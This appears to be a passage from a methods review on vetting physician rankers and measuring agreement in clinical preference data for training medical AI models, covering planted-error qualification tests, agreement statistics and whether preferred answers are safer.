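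*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow US cancer guidelines. Language models wrote its 16,000 multiple-choice questions, and six "medical experts" reviewed 500 of them. The reviewers gave rubric ratings rather than rankings, scoring each question from 1 to 5 on five clinical criteria, including whether the answer marked as correct was safe. The paper's appendix describes none of the six as a practising physician. It lists a third-year medical student and five people from bioengineering, stem cell biology, statistical genetics, epidemiology and biology, all aged 24 to 28.

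The team then trained a model on the 500 scored questions and had it rate the remaining 15,500, or 97 percent of the set. On held-out questions, its mean squared error was 0.28, so its scores were typically about half a point away from the annotators'. This error measures how closely the model imitated the annotators. If they couldn't recognise an outdated leukemia regimen, a model that copied them perfectly would approve it too. Each question also had only one score per criterion, so it's impossible to tell from the scores whether a second expert would have agreed.

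The answer key is more trustworthy than the ratings because Li and colleagues took the correct answers from the guidelines' decision trees. The annotators' scores are reasonable evidence that the questions are coherent and look plausible to people with scientific training, but not that oncologists found them clinically sound.

### Do specialists choose differently?

Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues (2026), in *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, had specialists and nonspecialists judge the same answers to questions about cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. Ten nonspecialist physicians wrote 71 questions. Five board-certified cardiologists answered them, as did a GPT-4 chatbot with access to the 2020 Japanese guideline. The ten nonspecialists and three other cardiologists then chose the better answer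 in each pair without knowing the source of either. The study took place in Japanese, so the guideline and the language matched the physicians' own practice.

Nonspecialists chose the chatbot's answer 81.1 percent of the time and cardiologists 83.6 percent. These averages are close, but the two groups may have chosen differently on many questions. They would agree on about 71 percent of questions even if their choices were unrelated, because both usually chose the chatbot's answer.

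Individual nonspecialists varied much more, from 31.0 to 97.2 percent. Without the person at 31.0 percent, the nonspecialists' average would rise to 86.7 percent, above the published confidence interval of 78.1 to 83.8. That interval treats 710 judgments as independent, although they came from ten people. In a panel this small, the choice of one ranker can matter more than the choice between specialists and nonspecialists. Fujiki and colleagues also asked only the cardiologists to rate accuracy, so their results don't show which group is better at spotting a dangerous answer. They call for further study of false statements by the chatbot.

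*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) also tests whether physicians' disagreement changes when they grade cases within their own specialty. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria for grading a model's replies. The analysis found no detectable effect (p = 0.40). But the analysts had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person usually graded, and they warn that they could have missed a real effect.

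Other researchers assume that the more specialized physician is the better judge. In *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, specialists preferred answers by Google's Med-PaLM 2 to answers by generalist physicians 65 percent of the time, though overall they preferred other specialists' answers to the model's. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, subspecialist cardiologists compared 107 pairs of assessments that general cardiologists wrote with and without AMIE. They preferred the AI-assisted version in 46.7 percent of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7 percent, and had no preference in the rest. Neither result shows what generalists would have chosen from the same pairs.

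The case for matching specialists to response pairs in their field therefore rests mainly on common sense. A developer could test it cheaply by giving GPs and ophthalmologists the same response pairs about eye emergencies, some with planted errors. If the GPs catch as many errors as the ophthalmologists, the project can use more GPs.

Physicians agree with each other more often than with lay raters, but the gap is smaller than one might expect. In the ClinAlign data, individual physicians matched the original users' choices on 60 to 64 percent of pairs. Two physicians would match each other on about 70 percent, a figure calculated from the 55.2 percent of pairs on which all three physicians agreed.

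Lay people also seem to look for different things than physicians do. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes ten lay people and five physicians who rated chatbot answers to patient-style questions. The lay people rated every model favorably, with little difference between models. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered those answers more accurate and complete. With so few raters, this is weak evidence at most. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study of lay people in urban India, many participants expected medical advice to end in a treatment, and several argued that a consultation without a prescription had little value. A ranker with that expectation would mark down correct advice to rest and wait. Patients are the right people to judge whether they can understand a reply, but developers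 shouldn't use their preferences as evidence that it is safe.

### A test with planted errors

A qualification test directly checks whether a ranker notices dangerous errors. The developers copy a sound answer and insert one dangerous error, keeping the length and tone the same so that style doesn't reveal the error. Two specialists then independently confirm against a guideline that the error is dangerous.

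The errors in the test should follow the hazard log and include omissions, as in the draft that ignores the blow to the head. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded visits, notes that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The test also needs some pairs with no dangerous error, to expose rankers who flag everything, and some in which both answers are dangerous.

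Rankers should have to mark the error as well as choose an answer, because someone who notices 80 percent of the errors and guesses on the rest will choose the safe answer 90 percent of the time.

Suppose a ranker marks the error in 18 of 20 pairs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 70 to 97 percent, so 20 pairs are too few to show whether this person misses almost one dangerous error in three or only one in thirty. The table shows how often rankers of different ability would pass.

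| True detection rate | Chance of passing at 18 of 20 | Chance of passing at 86 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | over 99% |
| 90% | 68% | 93% |
| 80% | 21% | 8% |
| 70% | 4% | under 1% |

On a 20-pair test, about a third of the rankers who catch 90 percent of errors fail, and a fifth of those who catch only 80 percent pass. A 100-pair test separates the two groups much better, but it would take more than four hours at MedArena's average of 2.5 minutes per pair and cost about $100 per physician at ClinAlign's rate of pay. Testing 111 physicians would cost about $11,100, compared with $15,173 for all of ClinAlign's physician work.

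A cheaper approach is to start with a test of 20 pairs, each containing a planted error, and a pass mark of 15. Rankers who catch 90 percent of errors pass 99 percent of the time, while those who catch half pass only 2 percent. The developers then hide more planted errors among the ordinary pairs and keep those pairs out of the training data. The hidden pairs also check how careful physicians are during ordinary ranking, since they are presumably more careful when they know they are being tested.

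Few projects will collect enough results to certify each ranker individually. ClinAlign's physicians made about 190 choices each, so planting an error in every tenth pair would give only 19 results per person. The developers can measure the pool more precisely, because 111 physicians with 20 planted errors each provide 2,220 results. The errors have to vary between physicians, because if everyone sees the same 20, the result applies only to those errors.

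The test should use the same conditions as the real ranking, including access to references. Fujiki and colleagues let their answering cardiologists use guidelines and medical databases but not generative AI. The same rule makes sense for rankers, because otherwise the "physician preference" may come from another chatbot. Developers should also record the time per pair and compare it with the length of the answers. They have good reason to exclude a ranker who works fast and misses errors, but not one who is only fast, because an experienced specialist may see the error in the first line.

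Rankers also need a way to decline. MedArena's "neither" option is useful but ambiguous, because a clinician could choose it when both answers are dangerous or when both are dull. One clinician, looking at a slide of brain tissue, commented "Both are wrong" and noted that one model had identified it as liver. Fujiki and colleagues allowed no ties. For safety work, "both unsafe" should be a separate option. The developers should add these failures to the hazard log and remove the pairs from preference training, because training on them would make the less dangerous answer more likely. Rankers should also have an "outside my field" option so that they don't have to guess. If many GPs choose it for eye problems, the project needs ophthalmologists.

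Rankers and organisers should disclose any employment, shares or consulting work connected with the developer, its competitors or the makers of the drugs and tests mentioned in the answers. For example, one of MedArena's authors works at Doximity, which verifies the site's users and offers a chatbot, DoxGPT. MedArena leaves DoxGPT out of its comparisons because the site can't connect to it, but readers should still know about the author's job.

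### What vetting does to the pool

Vetting takes time from physicians who have little of it, and those who volunteer and pass may come disproportionately from teaching hospitals. They may also resemble the people who wrote the test. That matters because physicians legitimately disagree. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians decided 50 cases in which medical values conflict, and any two of them made the same choice in between 38 and 82 percent of the cases. A developer who removed everyone with unusual choices as a form of quality control would teach the model one group's values.

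Developers should test physicians only for errors that a guideline or drug reference can settle. Approving ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin should count as an error because it misses a hazard, but preferring comfort to a longer life for a frail patient should not, because that is a matter of judgment. Passing should never depend on agreeing with the majority. Developers should also report who failed, by specialty, region and first language, and recruit replacements from any group that the test has reduced.

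Excluding physicians who often miss dangerous errors may be worth having fewer rankings. Suppose a pool has 40 rankers, of whom 30 miss 10 percent of dangerous errors and ten miss half. On average, they miss 20 percent. Excluding the ten would remove a quarter of the rankings and halve the rate of missed errors.

Physicians need vetting even if their grades barely differ. A second objection to vetting is that the choice of physician hardly matters, since the physician's identity accounts for only 2.4 percent of the variation in grades in the HealthBench data. That figure measures how far physicians differ from one another, so it would be low even if nearly all of them missed the same error. Most of the physicians in Biro's study failed to deal properly with the planted errors, and no measure of agreement would have revealed that.

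Vetting is hardest to defend in small specialties, where a strict test may leave only one or two rankers and the model would learn their individual habits. Loosening the test would hide the shortage of qualified rankers without fixing it. If the developers can't find enough ophthalmologists who pass, they should exclude eye problems from the model's intended use.

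## Measuring whether the rankings are consistent

A planted error shows whether a physician notices a danger that the developers already know about. Most pairs contain no planted error, so there is no correct answer to check the physician's choice against. The developers can check three kinds of consistency instead: whether a physician makes the same choice again later, whether different physicians make the same choice, and whether one physician's choices fit into a single ranking. Each needs a separate test, because a physician who always prefers the longer answer will repeat her choices perfectly even if all her colleagues disagree with her.

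### Showing a physician the same pair twice

To test whether physicians repeat their choices, the developers hide some earlier pairs among new ones, preferably after at least two weeks, so that the physicians are less likely to remember them. The developers should also swap the left and right answers, because a physician who always clicks on the left answer would repeat every choice if the order stayed the same and none if it changed.

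Direct evidence on physicians' rankings is scarce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten lay users compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 pairs, or 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 percent where they had called it "slightly better", although with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

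If a person has a settled preference but expresses it only with probability q, two of her choices match with probability q² + (1 − q)². At q = 0.8 this is 0.68, so someone who goes against her own preference one time in five would match herself 68 percent of the time. The same formula applies to two physicians who share a settled preference. In the ClinAlign data, two physicians would agree on about 70 percent of pairs. Their disagreements could come from different opinions or from a shared opinion expressed unreliably. Agreement between physicians can't distinguish these explanations, so a repeat test is needed, in which the same physician judges the same pair again.

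Clinicians do not always repeat their own judgments on borderline cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites a study in which pathologists re-examining breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, gave the same diagnosis as before only 53 percent of the time. Consistency can also depend on the criterion. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, expert raters scored model outputs again after a break. One rater changed many judgments about factuality, while all were more consistent on conciseness. Developers should therefore report how consistently raters repeat their safety judgments separately from their consistency on other criteria.

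Clinicians can also be consistent in their own ratings and still disagree with each other. In *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, 79 raters in German hospitals judged the value of pharmacists' interventions, and 61 of them did so again after 14 days. Each rater's two sets of scores for clinical value matched fairly well, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.74, where 1 means perfect consistency. Agreement between raters was poor, and even lower among the 31 with at least ten years' experience.

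Removing the least consistent rankers may change the overall results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined this using non-physicians' ratings of harmful prompts. When two prompts meant the same thing but were worded differently, 16.7 percent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts, and the remaining annotators rated prompts as more harmful on average.

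That may not be a safety gain. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also point out that consistency checks miss a person who misreads a criterion the same way every time. A physician who takes "safer" to mean "sends more patients to hospital" would pass any repeat test. Developers can detect this misreading only by asking rankers to explain some of their choices.

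### Choices that form a cycle

A physician's choices form a cycle if she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen when she changes her criterion from pair to pair. She might prefer A to B because A mentions the warfarin clinic, B to C because B is shorter, and C to A because C is easier to understand.

A single full ranking can't contain a cycle, because a physician who has to put three answers in order must break any cycle in her preferences. The pairs that developers derive from her ranking won't contradict each other, however uncertain she was, so the absence of cycles in such data isn't evidence that her preferences are consistent. To test for cycles, the developers have to show her the three pairs separately, mixed in with other work.

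Three pairs can come out in eight ways, and two of these are cycles, so a physician who chose at random would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time. If she has a real order in mind but makes an independent slip on each pair with probability e, the chance of a cycle is

(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

This gives 9 percent for e = 0.1 and 16 percent for e = 0.2. The chance that a physician reverses a choice when she sees the same pair again is 2e(1 − e), twice as high. If she reverses 32 percent of her choices, slips alone would produce cycles in about 16 percent of triples, and usually fewer, because the best and worst of three answers are easier to tell apart. A clearly higher cycle rate suggests that she is switching criteria, in which case asking about safety and style separately may help. With 100 triples the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so most projects will have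 to pool results across physicians.

Cycles matter in training because a reward model gives each answer one score, and no three scores can satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The best Bradley-Terry fit to a single cycle gives all three answers the same score. If one of them is dangerous, these comparisons don't lower its score below the other two.

### Four measures of agreement between physicians

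Percent agreement is easy to understand, but two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Several statistics correct for this chance agreement.

| Statistic | Suitable data | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two physicians choosing between categories | (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if each physician kept her own share of A and B choices but made them at random |
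| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of physicians, including those who judged only some cases; categories, ranks or scores | 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected after pooling all judgments and dealing them out at random |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more physicians choosing between categories | The same formula as kappa, but with two options Pe = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of A choices |
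| Kendall's W | m physicians who each rank the same n answers | 12S/(m²(n³ − n)), where S is the sum of squared differences between each answer's rank total and the average rank total |

Kappa, alpha and AC1 equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kendall's W also equals 1 for perfect agreement, but it averages 1/m for random rankings by m physicians. If two physicians rank the warfarin answers A, B, C, D and a third misses the drug interaction and ranks them D, A, B, C, W is 0.47, compared with an average of 0.33 for three random rankings. If the third physician had ranked them C, B, A, D instead, all three would have put D, the ibuprofen answer, last, and W would be 0.64. W alone doesn't show whether the physicians disagree about a danger or about wording.

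Alpha is often the most practical choice for preference projects because few rankers see every pair. Analysts commonly treat values below about 0.67 as too low to rely on, and the value for the CLEO raters was below that threshold.

### When most choices go the same way

Suppose two physicians compare the tuned model's answer (A) with the SFT model's answer (B) for 100 prompts. Each prefers A 85 times, and they agree on 80 prompts.

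| | Physician 2 prefers A | Physician 2 prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 prefers A | 75 | 10 |
| Physician 1 prefers B | 10 | 5 |

For kappa, the expected agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.745)/0.255, or 0.22. Alpha is also 0.22. For AC1, the expected agreement is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, so AC1 is (0.80 − 0.255)/0.745, or 0.73. Most readers would call agreement poor at 0.22 and good at 0.73, but both values come from the same 100 comparisons.

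Researchers often explain a low kappa as a side effect of skewed data and report AC1 instead, which can hide the disagreement that matters most for safety. At least one physician preferred B for 25 prompts, but both preferred it for only five. If B mostly wins when the tuned model has left out something urgent, the physicians agreed on only one in five of the most important cases. AC1 is high because they usually agree on the common choice, even though they rarely agree on the uncommon one, which is why kappa is low.

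The result also depends on how the developers code the choices. If they record "left" or "right" instead of the model's name, and the sides are assigned at random, each physician will choose left about half the time. Kappa, alpha and AC1 will then all be near 0.60. Developers should therefore publish the two-by-two table and say what A and B stand for.

The same pattern appears in real grading. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers to 200 clinical questions were correct. They agreed 84.1 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61 and alpha of 0.60. Percent agreement and kappa differed most for two models that answered 13.6 and 16.6 percent of questions correctly. The physicians agreed much less about how difficult the questions were (alpha 0.21).

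Skew does not explain every low kappa. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) asked three board-certified physicians which of two replies sounded more like a real patient, with "comparable" as a third option. Two of the three agreed on 70 percent of the 41 dialogues, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was −0.06. Won and colleagues partly blame skew, but AC1, which is less sensitive to skew, was also only 0.06. Each pair of physicians agreed on just 29 to 42 percent of the dialogues, where random choices would give 33 percent. The 70 percent consensus is no better than chance either, because three people choosing at random among three options would produce at least two matching answers 78 percent of the time.

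One of the physicians, a gastroenterologist, answered "comparable" in 22 dialogues, mostly about problems outside the specialty. AC1 rose to 0.48 when the team counted only the other 19 dialogues. This is a reason to give rankers an "outside my field" option, but the team chose those 19 after seeing the answers, and the other two physicians agreed with each other no more often in them than in the full set.

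A reader should also check whether a published value is possible. *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction* gives a Cohen's kappa of −73.428 for eight surgeons' judgments of how easy the answers were. Kappa can't fall below −1, and Cohen's version measures agreement between only two raters.

The evaluation in *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) is a better example. The team chose alpha as its main statistic in advance and had all five reviewers rate the same 30 answers. It calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question are not independent. Developers should also ask about safety separately from overall preference. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), licensed clinicians agreed more often on which response was safer than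 on which they preferred overall.

### Where physicians disagree in HealthBench

In the HealthBench disagreement study, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments across 29,511 cases. In each case, usually two physicians decided whether a model's reply met a particular criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. The physicians judged single replies against a rubric rather than ranking them. Two physicians could disagree about whether a reply gives enough context and still agree that it is better than another.

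The physicians agreed in 77.5 percent of cases, but they marked the criterion as met 77 percent of the time, and with data this skewed they would often agree by chance. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, and the published rates imply a value of roughly 0.4, which is much less reassuring. Disagreement was somewhat higher than average, at 25.8 percent, on emergency referrals, the judgments a triage model depends on most.

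The analysts then divided the variation in the judgments by source. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4 percent and the criterion for 15.8 percent, which left 81.8 percent unexplained. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so the disagreement does not come mainly from a few unusually strict or lenient graders.

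The analysts attribute the unexplained 81.8 percent of the variance to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to random variation in each physician's judgment. That share is probably too high. Their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between replies that met the criterion and replies that didn't. With two physicians per case, a disagreement rate of 22 percent corresponds to a variance within cases of about 0.11, or some 60 percent of the total of 0.18. Disagreement is still the largest part, but roughly a fifth of the total variance probably comes from those real differences between replies. Since no physician judged the same case twice, it is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments.

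Missing information has the clearest effect on disagreement between graders. Another group of physicians had tagged some prompts as lacking context or having ambiguous wording. Graders disagreed in 28.0 percent of these cases and in 13.2 percent of those tagged as having no uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). For a separate tag that covered only missing context, the odds were 1.56 times as high. Where the prompt was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain, graders disagreed in 13.4 percent of cases, about the same as with no uncertainty.

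Adding the missing facts to every prompt would be a mistake for the triage model, because real patients leave things out and false confidence about a missing fact is one of the hazards in the log. It is better to keep the gaps and tell rankers to prefer the draft that asks about them. But clearer instructions would probably leave most of the disagreement in place, because the uncertainty tags explained only about 3 percent of its variation.

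The study found no effect of specialty, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because on average only 42 percent of a physician's cases belonged to the specialty the analysts inferred for that physician.

### What extra physicians add

If each physician is right about 75 percent of pairs and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

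The gain depends on how good the physicians are.

| Number of physicians | Majority right, each 75% accurate | Majority right, each 60% accurate | Majority right, each 40% accurate | At least one right, each 40% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 84% | 65% | 35% | 78% |
| 5 | 90% | 68% | 32% | 92% |
| 7 | 93% | 71% | 29% | 97% |

If only 40 percent of physicians notice a danger, adding voters makes the majority more likely to miss it. Sending a pair to a specialist whenever any physician marks it unsafe avoids this problem but causes more false alarms. If each physician wrongly flags 5 percent of safe pairs, a panel of three sends 14 percent of safe pairs to the specialist, and a panel of seven sends 30 percent.

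For scores, if one rating has reliability r, a similar formula gives the reliability of the mean of k ratings as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, five clinicians rated answers from four systems. Reliability (ICC) was 0.109 for a single rating and 0.379 for the mean of five, as the formula predicts. Reaching 0.80 would take about 33 clinicians. Yet clinicians ranked the same system first 63 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. A panel that can identify the best system overall can still be far too small to score a single answer reliably.

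All these gains require independent errors. If three physicians make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every pair, but their majority is right only 75 percent of the time, the same as any one of them. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree on only 62.5 percent of pairs, but the majority is right 84 percent of the time. Physicians could share errors because they trained on the same outdated guideline, or because a fluent answer distracts all of them from the same omission.

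### Agreement after blinding fails

Physicians may also agree because they recognize which model wrote an answer and share an expectation about that model. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. Three experts in oral and maxillofacial surgery scored answers to 50 questions based on the German guideline for mouth cancer. Some of the models could look up the guideline and often cited it, which made their answers identifiable. The team removed the citations, had the experts score the answers again, and asked them to guess which answers came from a model with access to the guideline. Of the experts' 1,498 guesses, 98.5 percent were correct.

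The experts agreed almost perfectly in both rounds, with an ICC of 0.959 for accuracy in the first round and 0.965 for their combined scores in this one. But together they had raised the average accuracy score for one chatbot with access to the guideline from 3.80 to 4.78 out of 5. Vollmer and colleagues consider the rise consistent with expectation bias. They based their main conclusions on records of what the models had looked up, because even an automated judge that agreed with the experts could share their bias.

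If a developer asks rankers to guess which draft came from the tuned model, a high success rate should be treated as a warning that the rankings may be biased. It doesn't prove bias, since rankers may recognize the model's drafts because they are more complete. The safety claim then needs evidence that depends less on the rankers' impressions, such as a count of the answers that fail to meet a guideline.

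### When to keep disagreement in the labels

Developers often replace several physicians' choices with the majority choice before training. Whether they should depends on why the physicians disagreed. If two of three prefer ibuprofen for the man on warfarin, the developers should check a drug reference and overrule the majority. If the physicians understood the instructions differently, the developers should rewrite the instructions and collect the rankings again. If the physicians understood the case but weighed its risks and benefits differently, the developers should keep their separate choices.

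*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.244 for 25 physicians' choices on 50 dilemmas. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option won more than 70 percent of the votes. Agreement was low partly because the team selected cases that force a trade-off. In a separate re-annotation, eight physicians marked whether each option promoted, violated or did not affect each of four values, such as the patient's autonomy. Their agreement was also low (alpha = 0.527), but 83 percent of their disagreements were about whether a value was involved at all, rather than whether the option promoted or violated it.

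The simplest way to keep a split is to train on the share of votes. If 60 percent of physicians prefer A and 40 percent prefer B, the reward model's loss becomes

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = log 1.5, or about 0.41. But with a majority label, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart as if the physicians had been unanimous.

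Training on vote shares preserves the split in the reward model but not necessarily in the tuned model. Under the formula that RLHF and DPO share, tuning multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by exp(d/β). With β at 0.1, this is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the SFT model was equally likely to give either answer, the ideal tuned model would choose A about 98 percent of the time, although four in ten physicians preferred B. Setting β to 1 would reproduce the 60–40 split, but it would also weaken everything else the model learns from the rankings.

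Even an exact 60–40 split would be a strange goal for patient care, since the advice a patient received would depend on chance. When physicians disagree about whether a frail patient should go to hospital for treatment, a better draft describes both options and asks the patient what matters most to them. The developers can add such a draft to the comparison and ask physicians on both sides whether they would accept it. They should also store each physician's original choice, because nobody can tell from a single combined label whether the panel was divided or unanimous.

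## Testing whether the preferred answer is the safer one

Physicians can agree on which answer they prefer even when that answer is dangerous. To check whether preference follows safety, the developers need two records of the same comparison: the physician's choice, and her rubric rating of each answer on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. For each criterion they then calculate

Δ = rating of the chosen answer − rating of the rejected answer

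If Δ is negative, the physician chose the answer she rated as less safe. The contradiction rate is the share of comparisons in which this happens. The non-informativeness rate also includes ties, where Δ is zero.

Suppose a physician rates the harmlessness of answers from −2 to +2. Answer A tells a man on warfarin to take paracetamol and mention it to his clinic, while answer B only recommends paracetamol. She prefers A. If she rated both +2, the difference between the ratings (Δ) is zero, and her choice gives no information about harmlessness. If she instead prefers a well-written answer recommending ibuprofen that she rated lower for harmlessness, her choice contradicts her ratings.

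### Clinicians' choices and their own ratings

In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, applied this audit to data from the MOOVE platform. Clinicians on MOOVE compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them and rate the answers against a rubric. The data contain 26,804 comparisons by at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries, covering 13 models and 76 specialties. Ratings run from −2 to +2, and the team counts −1 or −2 as a clinically meaningful failure.

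Only 5,168 of the comparisons, or 19 percent, had all the data the audit needed, including ratings of both answers. These may not be typical of the rest. The table shows how the ratings compared. The paper gives the contradiction and non-informativeness rates, and the other percentages are calculated from them.

| Criterion | Comparisons | Chosen answer rated higher | Tie | Chosen answer rated lower | Chosen answer rated higher, ignoring ties |
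|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5,162 | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 5,164 | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 3,807 | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 3,812 | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, partly because the chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46.0 percent of comparisons. But most of these were ties: the two answers were rated equally harmless in 42.0 percent of all comparisons, and the chosen answer was rated less harmless in only 4.0 percent. If two answers are equally harmless, a physician does no harm by choosing the clearer one. When clinicians rated the answers differently on harmlessness, they chose the more harmless one 93 percent of the time. The chosen answer had no advantage on any safety criterion in only 19.8 percent of comparisons.

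A tie can also be between two bad answers, such as two that both score −2. The paper doesn't separate these ties from ties between two good answers, but its failure rates give a rough limit on how many there could be. In its main results, no model failed on harmlessness in more than 18 percent of ratings. If the audited comparisons are similar, both answers failed in at most 18 percent of them. At least 24 of the 42 percentage points would then be ties between answers that scored zero or better.

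The 93 percent figure is probably too high, because the same person made the choice and gave the ratings. A clinician who likes an answer may rate it generously on everything, a tendency known as the halo effect. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same laboratory, reports that clinicians in MOOVE rated their chosen answers higher by an average of 0.76 points on harmlessness, 0.87 on clarity, and 1.05 on relevance and completeness. They also rated them an average of 0.48 points higher on fairness, even though two answers to the same clinical question often can't differ much in fairness.

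A language model that judged the answers scored the chosen ones only 0.03 points higher on both harmlessness and fairness. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that the model is worse than clinicians at telling answers apart on these criteria. They may be right, but a halo effect in the clinicians' ratings would also widen the gap between their scores for chosen and rejected answers.

The 4.0 percent contradiction rate, by contrast, probably underestimates how often clinicians choose the more dangerous answer. A physician who overlooks the warfarin interaction will rate the ibuprofen answer as harmless and may also prefer it, in which case the audit records no contradiction. The audit only detects dangers that the physician noticed and accepted anyway. Detecting the ones she missed requires a second physician to rate the answers without seeing her choice, preferably against a guideline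 or drug reference.

A second opinion without such a reference would be unreliable. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* found only slight agreement between raters on which response was safer (Fleiss' kappa = 0.184).

### Do surface features matter more than safety?

Elhassan and colleagues also tested which differences between two answers best predict the clinician's choice. They fitted a logistic regression to each of three groups of features, then one to all the features together. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo R-squared:

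R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model) / (log-likelihood of a model without features)

Here the model without features gives each answer a 50 percent chance. A value of 0 means the features predict the choices no better than a coin toss, and 1 means they predict every choice with certainty.

| Features | Pseudo R-squared |
|---|---|
| Safety: ratings of accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Behavior: refusing to answer, advising escalation | 0.0002 |
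| Surface: length, ratings of clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

The team converts the first three values into shares of 48.3, 0.1 and 51.6 percent, and concludes that surface features explain slightly more of the preference than safety does. These shares count the overlap between safety ratings and surface features twice. Adding surface features to the safety ratings raises the fit by 0.180, from 0.551 to 0.731, and adding safety ratings to surface features raises it by 0.143. The remaining 0.408, more than half of the total, could come from either group, because clinicians tended to rate the same answers higher on safety, clarity and completeness. This division is rough because pseudo R-squared values don't strictly add up. Either a halo effect or answers that really are better in every way would produce this overlap.

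The comparison also depends on treating completeness as a surface feature. In the triage example, the draft that ignores the blow to the man's head is dangerous because it is incomplete. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, instead classify completeness as clinical content, along with accuracy and awareness of context, and classify communication and instruction-following as presentation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on grading criteria for hospital cases. Graded by a language model, it scored 21 percentage points higher than GPT-5 on completeness and three points lower on communication, so a model can improve on one without improving on the other. Its answers were almost three times as long as GPT-5's, which shows how hard it is to separate completeness from length.

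In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine* (Klug, Burger and colleagues, 2026), experts likewise rated answers from a model called Meditron-3 as acceptable on clarity but found that they fell short on completeness and on following guidelines. Gringras argues more generally that the main AI safety benchmarks measure only the harm done by what a model says. His benchmark, IatroBench, uses 60 clinical scenarios and scores harm from omissions on a separate scale.

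In the MOOVE ratings that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues published, chosen and rejected answers differed most in relevance and completeness. If Elhassan and colleagues had counted completeness as a safety feature, the safety group would probably have predicted preference better than the surface group, so their data don't support the claim that presentation outweighs safety. The best way to settle this would be to split completeness into two ratings, one for missing information that could affect the patient's safety and one for missing detail that is optional.

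The near-zero result for behavior also needs careful interpretation. The team used text rules to detect refusals and advice to escalate, and both were rare. The rules found escalation advice in 1.1 to 7.5 percent of answers, depending on how the paper divides the data. A feature that rarely differs between two answers can't explain many choices, however strongly physicians react to it. The triage model's developers would need to compare drafts with and without urgent advice, in cases that call for it and in cases that don't.

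### Why the ranking of models is weaker evidence

*Preferred, Not Safer* also compares whole models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B ranked first in preference but had the highest failure rate on harmlessness, at 18.0 percent. The paper contrasts it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a "more conservative" model that ranked second and failed in 7.2 percent of ratings. DeepSeek-Chat ranked third and had the lowest failure rate, at 5.0 percent. GPT-4o ranked last and failed in 15.7 percent.

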